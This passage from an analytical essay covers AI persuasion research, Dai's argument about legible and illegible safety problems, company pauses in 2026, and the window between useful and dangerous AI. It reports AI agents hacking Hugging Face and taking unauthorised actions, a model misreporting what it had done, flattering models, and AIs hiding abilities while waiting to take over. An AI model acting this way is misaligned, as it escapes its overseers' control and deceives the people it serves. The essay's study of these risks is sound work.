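The ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. The instruction to be accurate removed about two thirds of the harm and kept most of the benefit, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. After the misleading conversations, the researchers had an AI correct its own false claims, and belief in the theories fell below its starting level. So developers can build models that favour the truth, and people can recover from being misled. But the correction came last and nobody argued against it, which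 rarely happens in politics.

Persuasion on ordinary political questions follows a similar pattern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults across 707 issues. Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Telling one version of GPT-4o to focus on information reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, increased persuasion by less than one percentage point.

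False claims don't seem to make AI more or less persuasive. Telling one model to invent evidence made it no more convincing. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found almost no relation between how many of a speaker's claims were inaccurate and how much listeners felt that the speaker had lied or made things up. Facts and reasoning persuaded people in the research on conspiracy theories, but this finding suggests that people may respond in much the same way to statements that merely look like facts.

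The later study also found that, across 18,978 conversations, AI changed opinions more than online volunteers, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. It beat the debaters by 4.6 percentage points. When the same AI coached the debaters, it still beat them by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Relative to a control group, AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm did.

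When Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2024 experiments, the effect on conspiracy beliefs had held steady for two months. Perhaps changes in factual beliefs last longer than changes in policy opinions, or perhaps two months was too soon to see the decline. If persuasion wears off, the side that can talk to people most often has an advantage, and so do the owners of the chatbots people already use every day.

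People already use AI in politics outside experiments. According to Hackenburg and Wagner's team, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use it to hold text conversations with voters. The team also says AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums. Evidence of this use doesn't show how many people AI has misled.

A chatbot can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If 14% of a chatbot's answers about how to vote were wrong, and the errors were independent, a voter who asked five such questions would have a 53% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

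### Flattery and reluctant users

People don't reliably prefer the tools that help them. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, participants rated the AI that misled them as more collaborative than the one that corrected them, and they thought its arguments were better. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it, probably because it agreed with something they already half believed. In the charity experiment, participants preferred a facilitator that did not measurably improve agreement. Developers train and select models partly by what users like, so a company that follows its users' ratings could make its product worse at improving reasoning and cooperation.

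One of Douglas's readers called flattery probably the biggest barrier to using AI models as personal advisers, ahead of fabrication. Forethought suggests testing for flattery by asking a model the same question twice and reversing which answer would please the user. If the model's answer changes too, it is based on the user's preference rather than the evidence. Public rankings based on such tests would help people who want an honest adviser, but would do little for those who enjoy being flattered, who may include powerful officials surrounded by agreeable staff.

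The people who most need a tool may be the least likely to use it. The effect on conspiracy beliefs was larger among people who trusted AI more, and probably among more open-minded people. It was still substantial among those who scored low on either measure, so the bigger obstacle is getting them to start the conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* raises the same doubt about persuasion in general, because few people may choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot unless they are paid. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation, notes that some groups may be much less willing to accept AI as a mediator.

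A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a share $u$ of the people concerned use a tool, it changes users' beliefs by $d$ points, and a share $r$ of the change lasts, then

$$\text{average lasting change} = u \times d \times r.$$

Suppose one believer in ten agrees to talk and their belief falls by 13 points. If all of the change lasts, the average among all believers falls by 1.3 points. If only 15% of it lasts, roughly what happened with political opinions, the average falls by about 0.2 points. A tool can therefore work very well in an experiment and still barely affect public opinion. Tools for a few decision-makers avoid part of this problem, because a small number of users could be enough if they are the right people.

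### The argument from the internet

The internet made some things better and others worse, though people once expected it to make society wiser. Another of Douglas's readers wrote that if somebody had described both the internet and the language models of 2025 to him in 1980, he would have expected the internet to do far more for coordination and sensible decisions than the models. He expects language models to have similarly mixed effects, and campaigners for better uses of AI to have about as much influence as internet activists had.

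Someone who had been online since the early 1990s replied that the early internet did encourage cooperation. People cared about their reputations, and loosely organised systems worked surprisingly well. The writer blames the later damage less on the technology than on the targets companies set for it. In this account, some time after Facebook started, companies measured how much time people spent on their sites and learned that anger kept them there. The writer fears that demand from companies and security agencies for systems that are better at pursuing goals will push AI models the same way. This is one person's memory of a complicated history, but the cause given here is one that people could address.

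Douglas agreed that today's models will make the situation both better and worse by default, but he gave several reasons AI might still turn out better than the internet did. The dangers are more obvious, so people may be more motivated to cooperate. Heads of AI companies are somewhat worried about causing extinction, while the head of a social media company may be fairly comfortable with a product that harms society. Control over AI is concentrated in a few companies, which could make it easier to steer. And much of the benefit would come from helping a small number of powerful people, which is easier than changing how everyone uses the internet.

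The argument from concentration is the least convincing of these. Hackenburg and Wagner's team warn that companies controlling the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems argue for. A few companies also can't prevent misuse by behaving well, because their restraint covers only their own products. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers used a second model to choose a small open model's most persuasive replies. This made the small model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger system. Anyone with modest resources could do the same.

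### What a trial would have to show

A plan for surviving advanced AI shouldn't rely heavily on these tools until somebody has shown that one of them improved decisions in a real institution. A drug regulator, for instance, could randomly assign half of its review panels to use an AI facilitator. Experts who didn't know which panels had used it would later compare each decision with how the drug performed. The trial would have to count panels that received the tool but ignored it, since results from only the keenest users would make it look better than it was. An accurate forecasting system would fail this test if officials read its forecasts and then did what they had already planned.

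The people running the trial would also need to check whether the facilitator steered panels towards approval or rejection when the evidence didn't. They should also let drug companies use persuasive AI in their applications. None of the experiments described here gave each side an AI and had both try to persuade the same person at the same time, but these tools would face that situation in any dispute people cared about winning.

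Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of good decisions from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual standard of significance, researchers need roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

decisions with the tool and the same number without it. For an improvement from 50% to 60%, that is about 385 of each. Drug regulators, planning authorities and grant committees make enough decisions to supply them. Governments negotiating limits on AI do not, so the evidence would have to come from routine decisions, and anyone relying on it would need a reason to think that the benefit survives when the stakes are higher and the parties have more to gain by deceiving each other.

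## Would leaders recognise an unsolved problem and hold back?

A government, or a company about to release a model, can't wait for a safety problem to be solved unless it knows that the problem exists and is still unsolved. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks this makes some safety research harmful. He set out the argument in November 2025 in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He had been wondering why he felt bad that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, when he had often said that he wanted more philosophers to do such work.

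### Problems that leaders can't see

Dai calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't deploy an AI, or let anyone else deploy it, while the problem looked unsolved. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot that many people share, so leaders may go ahead without noticing it. Dai says problems fall on a spectrum between the two.

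Suppose leaders wait until researchers have solved every problem that the leaders can see. Solving those problems sooner then brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones. If researchers have a chance $h$ each year of solving the hidden problems, the chance that they succeed before deployment in year $T$ is

$$P(\text{solved in time}) = 1 - (1-h)^T.$$

With $h$ at 5%, the chance that someone solves the hidden problems in time is about 40% if deployment comes in year 10 and about 30% if it comes in year 7. So a team that solves the visible problems three years early lowers that chance by about ten percentage points.

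Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, much like work on AI capabilities. Making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for that problem to be solved too. In the example, they would have to wait 20 years on average.

Dai didn't give examples of hidden problems at first because he expected most readers to dismiss them. After many people asked, he listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. One is that people's moral views may come largely from competition for status, so an AI that faithfully acted on them could produce frightening results. Another is that the power AI gives people might corrupt their values. In a separate post, he adds the problem of AI welfare, which may depend on understanding consciousness.

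One reader suggested leaving most of these questions until after people had built a corrigible AI, since they could still correct it later. But the reader also noted that somebody would have to decide when and how to correct it, and that public pressure could replace right answers with wrong ones.

### If leaders wouldn't wait anyway

The same reader doubted what they called the "halt assumption", that leaders will stop AI development if they can see unsolved alignment problems. About a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot Grok, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI.

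The harm disappears without this assumption. Suppose extra research would solve the visible problems in year 7 instead of year 10, but companies will deploy in year 8 whatever happens. Researchers then have eight years to work on the hidden problems, with or without the extra research. The table gives the chance that researchers solve both kinds of problem before deployment.

| | Without the extra research | With the extra research |
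|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait for the visible problems | 40% | 30% |
| Companies deploy in year 8 regardless | 0% | 34% |

On these invented figures, the extra research is worth doing unless leaders are more than about 77% likely to wait. If companies were going to deploy in year 5, the research would come too late to help, but it wouldn't do any harm.

Making hidden problems visible also loses much of its value if leaders won't wait, though it could still attract researchers. If those researchers raised the yearly chance of solving the problems from 5% to 10%, the chance of solving them within eight years would rise from 34% to 57%.

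Dai replied to a similar objection by narrowing his claim to problems that are likely to delay deployment, which excludes a lot of safety work. Another reader thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor model spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The reader expected that if Carlsmith didn't work on the spec, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse spec.

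Leaders may also respond to safety research by taking more risk, without waiting for any particular problem. Economists call this risk compensation. In a simple model, Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, lets $S$ stand for the amount of safety work and $C$ for how capable an AI is or how widely a company deploys it. The company chooses $C$ to maximise

$$e^{-C/S}\,(C + k),$$

where the first factor is the chance of survival and $k$ is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The best choice is $C = S - k$, provided that $S$ is larger than $k$. With $k = 1$ and $S = 1$, the company deploys nothing and everyone survives. With $S = 2$, it deploys AI and the chance of survival is 61%. With $S = 4$, it deploys so much more that the chance falls to 47%.

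This changes if the company has little to gain by going further. If $C$ can't exceed 1, the company reaches that limit when $S = 2$, and doubling the safety work to 4 raises the chance of survival from 61% to 78%. Trammell compares this to aviation. If planes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. Once people were flying, further safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers had almost nothing to gain from flying more recklessly.

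One reader of Trammell's post saw no meaningful restraint in AI development, which would make safety work simply good. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance this would change.

### Whether fixing visible problems makes hidden ones worse

Wentworth agreed with much of Dai's conclusion for a different reason. He thought people often make progress on visible problems in ways that make the hidden problems worse. He wasn't very worried that this progress would make people overconfident. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's behaviour and training rewards whatever they rate highly. A model trained this way learns to avoid behaviour that looks bad, which isn't always the same as behaviour that is bad.

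Wentworth was also suspicious of arguments that people shouldn't improve something because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought the harm from capabilities research depended less on other people's mistakes, because the research directly builds something dangerous.

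Christiano had answered a version of Dai's argument almost three years earlier. He worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions. More ambitious methods, such as having AIs debate in front of a human judge, use many of the same techniques. He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen once systems were close to being dangerous, because researchers could then study real examples of deception.

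He didn't think leaving the basic problems unsolved would force anyone to look for deeper solutions. He thought developers would just use RLHF later, or patch the problems in cruder ways. His "wild guess" was that he had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

A reader strongly disagreed about the size of this effect. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, which he thought had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

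The disagreement is partly about how much earlier deployment would happen. In the worked example, bringing deployment forward from year 8 by a few days lowers the chance of solving the hidden problems by less than 0.1 percentage points, while bringing it forward by a year lowers the chance by about 3.5 points. Even the larger drop could be acceptable if the hidden problems were much easier to solve once researchers had dealt with the basic ones.

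Dai's classification also isn't fixed, because problems can become visible without anyone campaigning about them. One reader noted that many researchers expect alignment problems to become more apparent as AI becomes more capable, so they try to have solutions ready for when companies start looking. This is sensible for problems that cause small accidents before large ones, but it doesn't help with a problem that first becomes apparent in a catastrophe, or with a moral mistake that nearly everyone shares.

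### Can officials tell a real solution from a false one?

Leaders who recognise a problem may still accept a false solution to it. Soares raised this in 2022 in an imagined conversation with Andrew Critch, who stands for people seeking political solutions. When the imaginary Critch suggests that AI companies agree not to race, Soares replies that the chance passed in late 2015. He adds that even a successful alliance would have to end the danger before outsiders built a fatal AI, and its leaders would have to tell good plans from bad ones. When Critch suggests that governments regulate AI worldwide, Soares says that "the bureaucrats can't tell real solutions from bad ones" and that building an unaligned AI gets cheaper every year.

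If he is right, leaders could fail even on the problems Dai considers safest. Suppose a regulator approves 90% of real solutions and 30% of false ones, and one in five solutions companies submit is real. Fewer than half of the approved solutions would work.

Soares offers no evidence about regulators in particular. Officials also don't have to judge alone, and aviation regulators certify planes without building any. But aviation regulators can learn from crashes, whereas the first failure of a superintelligence might leave no chance to try again. Soares proposed that anyone more hopeful than he was test that hope by getting governments to coordinate on preventing pandemics, since the world had just had a warning.

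The American government's actions in June 2026 offer some evidence on this question. President Trump had recently signed an executive order giving national security officials a larger role in examining models before release, according to PBS. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that on 12 June the White House told Anthropic to limit its most powerful models to US nationals, which excluded many of Anthropic's own employees. In response, Anthropic suspended access for everyone. *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the frustration among security firms that wanted to use the models for defence.

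So officials were willing to act against a leading company at its customers' expense, though it is less clear whether they chose the right target. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Anthropic argued that rival systems, including OpenAI's, had the same capability that had alarmed the government. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, officials noticed a danger in one company's models and missed it in others. Sorting users by nationality also does nothing about a model that acts against its makers' wishes, so the episode offers little evidence of how officials would judge an alignment problem.

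### What companies did in 2026

Early in the year, companies seemed to be moving away from restraint. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its AI became so capable that the company couldn't be certain it was safe. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

On 5 June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic called for leading companies to slow down together. Four days later it released Claude Fable 5, though with safeguards that blocked dangerous requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days before the call. Anthropic's leaders evidently recognised a serious problem but didn't think it was a reason to hold back alone.

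Later in the year, companies did hold back several times.

| When | What the company did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 September | OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Its agents had hacked Hugging Face |
| By 1 September | Anthropic paused some training | Claude had taken unauthorised actions |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models until it had better safeguards | Agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites |
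| 28 September | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did badly on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions |
| 30 November | Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment first |

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the two earliest pauses. Anthropic had previously argued that there was no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules. It used its pause to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which its agents train. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited these pauses to a letter that both companies had endorsed within hours of its publication. One popular commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, hoped that next time companies would act before anyone lost control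 of an agent.

OpenAI's September decisions followed the same pattern. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company paused training after disclosing the agents' unauthorised actions. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking permission.

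These cases support half of Dai's assumption. Leaders sometimes hold back for problems they can see, even when they have to give up a product. But a model better at deception than Astra might have passed the same tests, and its dishonesty would have been a hidden problem. If OpenAI trains its next model until it passes, the training might remove the dishonesty, which would be real progress on alignment, or it might remove only the signs of dishonesty, which would be the kind of harm Wentworth described.

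The companies weren't waiting for alignment as a whole to be solved. Earlier that month, Pachocki had warned against scaling at full speed for much longer. Yet after the cancellation, OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence of restraint without a crisis. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company put off training and was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the public release and limits on employees' use of the model.

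Either way, six weeks is a short delay. In the worked example, adding six weeks to a seven-year wait raises the chance of solving the hidden problems from 30.2% to 30.6%. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay much, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

Amodei proposed a broader rule that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version itself. Amodei considers a complete pause in AI development unrealistic and undesirable, but he wants a federal body that can decide when a company must stop training. One advantage of a fixed waiting period, which Dai should like, is that it applies even when nobody can name an unsolved problem.

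Companies may abandon voluntary restraint in a close race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind in a simulated race chose less safe development. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* warns that if safety methods slow development and no law requires them, only cautious companies will use them, and a more reckless company could take the lead. This wouldn't happen if a safety method made products more useful, as RLHF did, because reckless companies would then want it too.

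### Laws, voters and international talks

American states have begun to require more openness from AI companies. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California has required developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, and from January 2027 New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will add yearly independent audits in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

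These duties should help officials see problems that companies already know about, but they don't require a company to wait for a solution. New York's largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than a day's revenue for any company the law covers. An auditor is also unlikely to report a problem that the whole field has overlooked.

Voters seem to want more than this. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), from the polling centre AP-NORC, reports that 64% of American adults held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. An advocacy group's poll, reported in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, found that voters preferred a ban to an unregulated industry. Advocacy polls deserve some suspicion, and this one doesn't show what voters think of policies between those two extremes. But Johnson reports that a backlash against AI and data centres helped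 to define the November midterm elections, and that the Democratic leader in the House had promised to make AI regulation a top priority.

Most of these voters probably aren't thinking about consciousness or the corruption of human values, but their caution can still serve Dai's purposes. If the public slows AI down because of jobs or data centres, researchers get the same extra years to work on hidden problems. Companies also can't speed deployment up just by fixing the safety problems that leaders can see. Broad public caution may therefore protect better against hidden problems than a detailed list of technical requirements.

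Dai similarly suggests that it may be more effective to convince leaders that they are probably missing important problems than to explain each one. He worries that MIRI focuses too much on takeover by misaligned AI, because an apparent breakthrough in alignment would then remove the public's reason for holding back. But nobody can say when a general warning stops applying, so a leader who accepted it completely would never deploy anything.

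International agreement is much further away. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), from The Science Diplomat, reports that governments agreed in November to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion, but left open whether the rules would be binding. Weapons that choose their own targets are a far more visible danger than anything on Dai's list.

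### What holding back would cost

Carlsmith examined the forms and drawbacks of restraint in a 2026 essay, writing for himself rather than for Anthropic. A single company can "burn a lead", which means using its advantage over competitors to work on safety, but this gives it only as much time as its lead. It can also drop out of the race and publish safety research that others can use. Restraint by many companies needs regulation or an agreement, and restraint by many countries is even harder to achieve. He is fairly pessimistic about national regulation and more so about international agreements. Governments already make companies show that planes and nuclear plants are safe, and he thinks it is reasonable to demand at least as much of AI companies.

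He argues that countries might have less reason to race than people assume. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% risk if its rival does. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%. Suppose the country values survival under its own leadership at 100, under shared leadership at 70 and under its rival's at 40.

| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
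|---|---|---|
| Country rushes | 50 | 50 |
| Country holds back | 16 | 63 |

The values are invented, and the table assumes that the country gets there first if both rush. The country does best by copying its rival, so two such countries could both hold back without being forced to, but only if they recognise the danger. A government that put the risk of rushing at 5% would value rushing at 95 and would rush whatever its rival did.

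*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a model of two firms that share the risk of a disaster. The firms may race forever if the risk is low, but they won't race if it is high. Holding back is harder to sustain if they can hide how capable their AI is.

Waiting also has a price even when everyone cooperates. People die of causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent, and civilisation faces other threats such as engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of death for an average person at 0.75% and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1%. If $b$ is one of these background risks and superintelligence would remove it, another year of waiting is worthwhile when

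$$r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{next year}} > b\,(1 - r_{\text{next year}}),$$

where $r$ is the risk from deploying superintelligence. If a year of research cut that risk from 20% to 18%, waiting would be worth it by either standard. If it cut the risk only from 20% to 19.8%, waiting would still be right for civilisation but wrong for people who cared only about their own survival. Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations and thinks at least a few years of delay would probably be justified. He criticises people who demand near-certainty before development resumes, because they ignore how much each further year achieves.

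Dai thinks some problems probably need a pause of several decades. One of his reasons is that AI poses many separate risks, so a short pause may help surprisingly little. Suppose there are five hidden problems, all five must be solved, and researchers have a 5% chance each year of solving each one. The chance of solving all five is 0.25% after seven years, 11% after 20 and 50% after 40. On Carlsmith's figures, a 40-year wait would carry a roughly 4% chance of some other existential catastrophe, and about a quarter of the people alive at the start would die if their yearly risk of death stayed the same.

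Carlsmith doubts that anyone could enforce such a long wait. A large coalition might control computing power well enough to stop dangerous AI for a few years, but better algorithms would gradually let secret projects catch up. Preventing that would take surveillance he finds frightening. Restraint could also concentrate AI development in one powerful project, or let authoritarian countries overtake democratic ones. He still thinks restraint is worth serious effort.

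He also sees a difficulty that MIRI's proposed full halt would postpone. Development can resume safely only if somebody examines the evidence that the next system is safe. Within one country, a regulator can do this and keep each company's secrets from its competitors. An international body would need staff whom both the United States and China trusted with the details of their most valuable technology. Each country would expect the other to learn those details and use them in any secret programme it was running. The inspectors may therefore never see the evidence they need to judge whether a problem is solved.

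## Is there enough time between useful AI and dangerous AI?

Every plan that relies on AI's help needs a period in which AI can greatly improve safety but can't yet overpower humanity. Carlsmith calls this window of useful AI the "sweet spot". It opens when the best AIs could radically improve safety research, risk evaluation or restraint, provided people can get them to do that work. It closes when AIs have a realistic chance of taking over despite everything people do to prevent it.

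### What sets the length of the window

Suppose a single number measured AI's ability. Let $U$ be the level at which AI becomes very useful for safety, $D$ the level at which it could overpower people, $d$ the number of months in which ability doubles, and $P$ the months for which every developer pauses. The window then lasts

$$L = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{D}{U}\right) + P \ \text{ months}.$$

If $D$ is eight times $U$, AI's ability has to double three times to cross the window. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If general ability grew at these rates, the window would last 24 months on the first estimate and 14 on the second. A defence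 that doubled the ability an AI needs to win would add eight months on the first estimate and 4.7 on the second. Stronger defences therefore add less time when AI is improving faster, while a six-month pause adds six months at either rate.

An AI's abilities can't be captured by a single number. Carlsmith notes that AIs might become good at helping rivals negotiate before they become good at alignment research, so the time between useful and dangerous AI may differ from one use to another.

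Carlsmith isn't sure that people will benefit from a window between useful AI and dangerous AI. AIs might become dangerous as soon as they become useful, or progress might be so fast that the window is too short to matter much. Even if the window is long enough, people might not be able to get the AIs to do the useful work.

How much time is enough depends partly on how fast AIs work. In Soares's hypothetical example, solving alignment requires 25 years of sequential thinking that adding people can't shorten. AIs that did the same thinking 50 times as fast would finish it in six months. But not all experiments will speed up that much, and companies can use the same AIs to make AI more capable, which shortens the time before AI becomes dangerous.

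If society can manage only a limited pause, Carlsmith thinks it would do more good during the window between useful and dangerous AI than before it, because AIs could spend the extra months on safety. But he also thinks we should be sceptical of people who race towards dangerous AI and promise to stop at the last moment, and that earlier pauses might make later ones easier by giving everyone practice. People could still use AI for safety work after the window closed, but they would be relying on AIs that could take over to choose not to.

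### Is any safe AI strong enough?

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that any AI powerful enough to stop others from building a catastrophic AI would itself be dangerous. In his view, a weak, safe AI wouldn't protect anyone, because others would soon be able to build a dangerous one. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others could do it too. Someone would therefore have to perform a *pivotal act*, a single action that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to indicate roughly how much power such an act would take.

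If people could do anything like that today, they wouldn't need to wait for AI. So the AI would have to work out things its makers couldn't, and Yudkowsky thinks any AI that could do so could also kill everyone. He concludes that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe. He thought using a language model to improve public debate, for instance, might be worthwhile but wouldn't stop the next developer.

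Yudkowsky can therefore accept that weak AI is useful and still deny that it is useful enough. His argument depends on the premise that safety takes one decisive act, which Christiano rejects in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano argues that aligned AIs could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the easy opportunities that a rogue AI would need to grow quickly, and that none of these has to be decisive. Carlsmith calls the combination a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Christiano adds that a developer powerful enough to destroy everyone's chips could also dictate terms to every government, so governments would see it as a threat to their existence.

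Small improvements can greatly reduce the risk, but they have to continue. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 20%, and each of ten improvements removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The risk falls to 7% a year, but at that rate the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 20 years is only 24%. Yudkowsky's argument would regain its force if improvements like these couldn't reduce some of the risk, for example because one developer ignored every warning and rule.

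Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about timing. He expects AIs to help with research in small ways well before they can double its pace. He thinks that by the time they can double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. But he grants that AI could go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable within a few years, possibly months. He also accepts that faster research doesn't guarantee a solution to alignment. His argument gives good reason to expect some time between useful and dangerous AI, but much less reason to expect that time to be long.

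*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a middle position. It replaces the pivotal act with an "AI defense system", without specifying what form the protection takes. Such a system would still need aligned AI capable enough to run it, so dropping the single act doesn't settle how powerful the helpful AI must be.

### What the AI of 2026 shows

By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures and were writing most of the leading laboratories' code. Some had outperformed experts on narrow alignment problems. None had taken over, which is good evidence that AI can become very useful before it can overpower people.

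The lack of an AI takeover so far is poor evidence about when the window between useful and dangerous AI will close. An AI that can't take over, one that could but doesn't want to, and one that is waiting for a better chance would all have looked much the same so far. Yudkowsky could also point out that useful AI hasn't stopped anyone from building a dangerous one.

Christiano doubts that AIs will hide their abilities while they wait, because training favours systems that do impressive work. This argument is convincing for abilities that developers reward, such as programming, but less so for abilities such as defeating the developer's own safeguards, which developers have no reason to reward outside special tests.

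Developers have already underestimated one ability that could help AI take over. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face by combining previously unknown security flaws with leaked login details. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Brockman writes that the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking ability. If developers also underestimate other such abilities, dangerous AI will arrive sooner than they expect.

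### A head start for defenders

Cybersecurity is a useful test case because the same AI skills help attackers and defenders, and researchers measure those skills closely. The window in this case is the time between when defenders get a new ability and when attackers get it.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. The company's last public model had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Mythos Preview found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could also write the code to exploit them. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* let companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft use the model to secure their own software, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Axios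 reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for limited release.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack. On an index built from about fifteen tests, which mostly measure the second skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A jump of that size uses up about seven months of the time between useful and dangerous AI in a single release. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought the model was roughly on trend given its larger size, but had still crossed a threshold at which AI hacking became "quite scary". Fairly steady progress can therefore still suddenly change what people have to defend against.

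The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI counted serious flaws recorded across 21 organisations and found 262% more in May than the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had probably risen sharply too. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already tried several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Earlier models may have been able to find many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, in which case defenders already had time to look for them and were slow to use it.

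The head start lasted about seven months. AISI found that in 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best closed models at hacking by 6 to 10 months. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell well short of the best models. Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

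Anthropic created this head start by controlling who could use its model. Access controls can't create one against a misaligned AI, because it always has access to its own abilities. A head start against such an AI lasts only while people can stop it from using those abilities successfully.

### The race over PHP

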